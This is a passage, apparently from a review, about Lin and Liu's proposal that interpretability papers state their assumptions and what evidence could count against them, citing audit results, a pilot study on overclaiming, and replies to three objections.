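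In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. Neither recorded a dedicated section in any paper, but this is weak evidence that the papers lacked one, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed poorly on whether abstracts disclosed assumptions at all, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

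A pilot study by Joshi and colleagues gives the complaint some independent support. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. The researchers think this happens because the field's vocabulary is still new rather than because the findings are unreliable.

Lin and Liu answer three objections. They tell researchers who regard interpretability as engineering that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. They tell those who think formal disclosure is premature that authors need only state what their own experiments already assume. They take the third objection, that authors would paste in the same list every time, more seriously, and want reviewers to look for real tests. Disclosure is far less of a burden than waiting for a proof, and it is compatible with both theory-first and experiment-first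 research.

Researchers would also need to say what evidence could count against their assumptions, which is more valuable than just listing them. Bricken and colleagues openly explained that superposition motivated their SAE, and for years most researchers accepted this without examining it further. A requirement to say what could count against it might have led someone to re-examine the neurons sooner.
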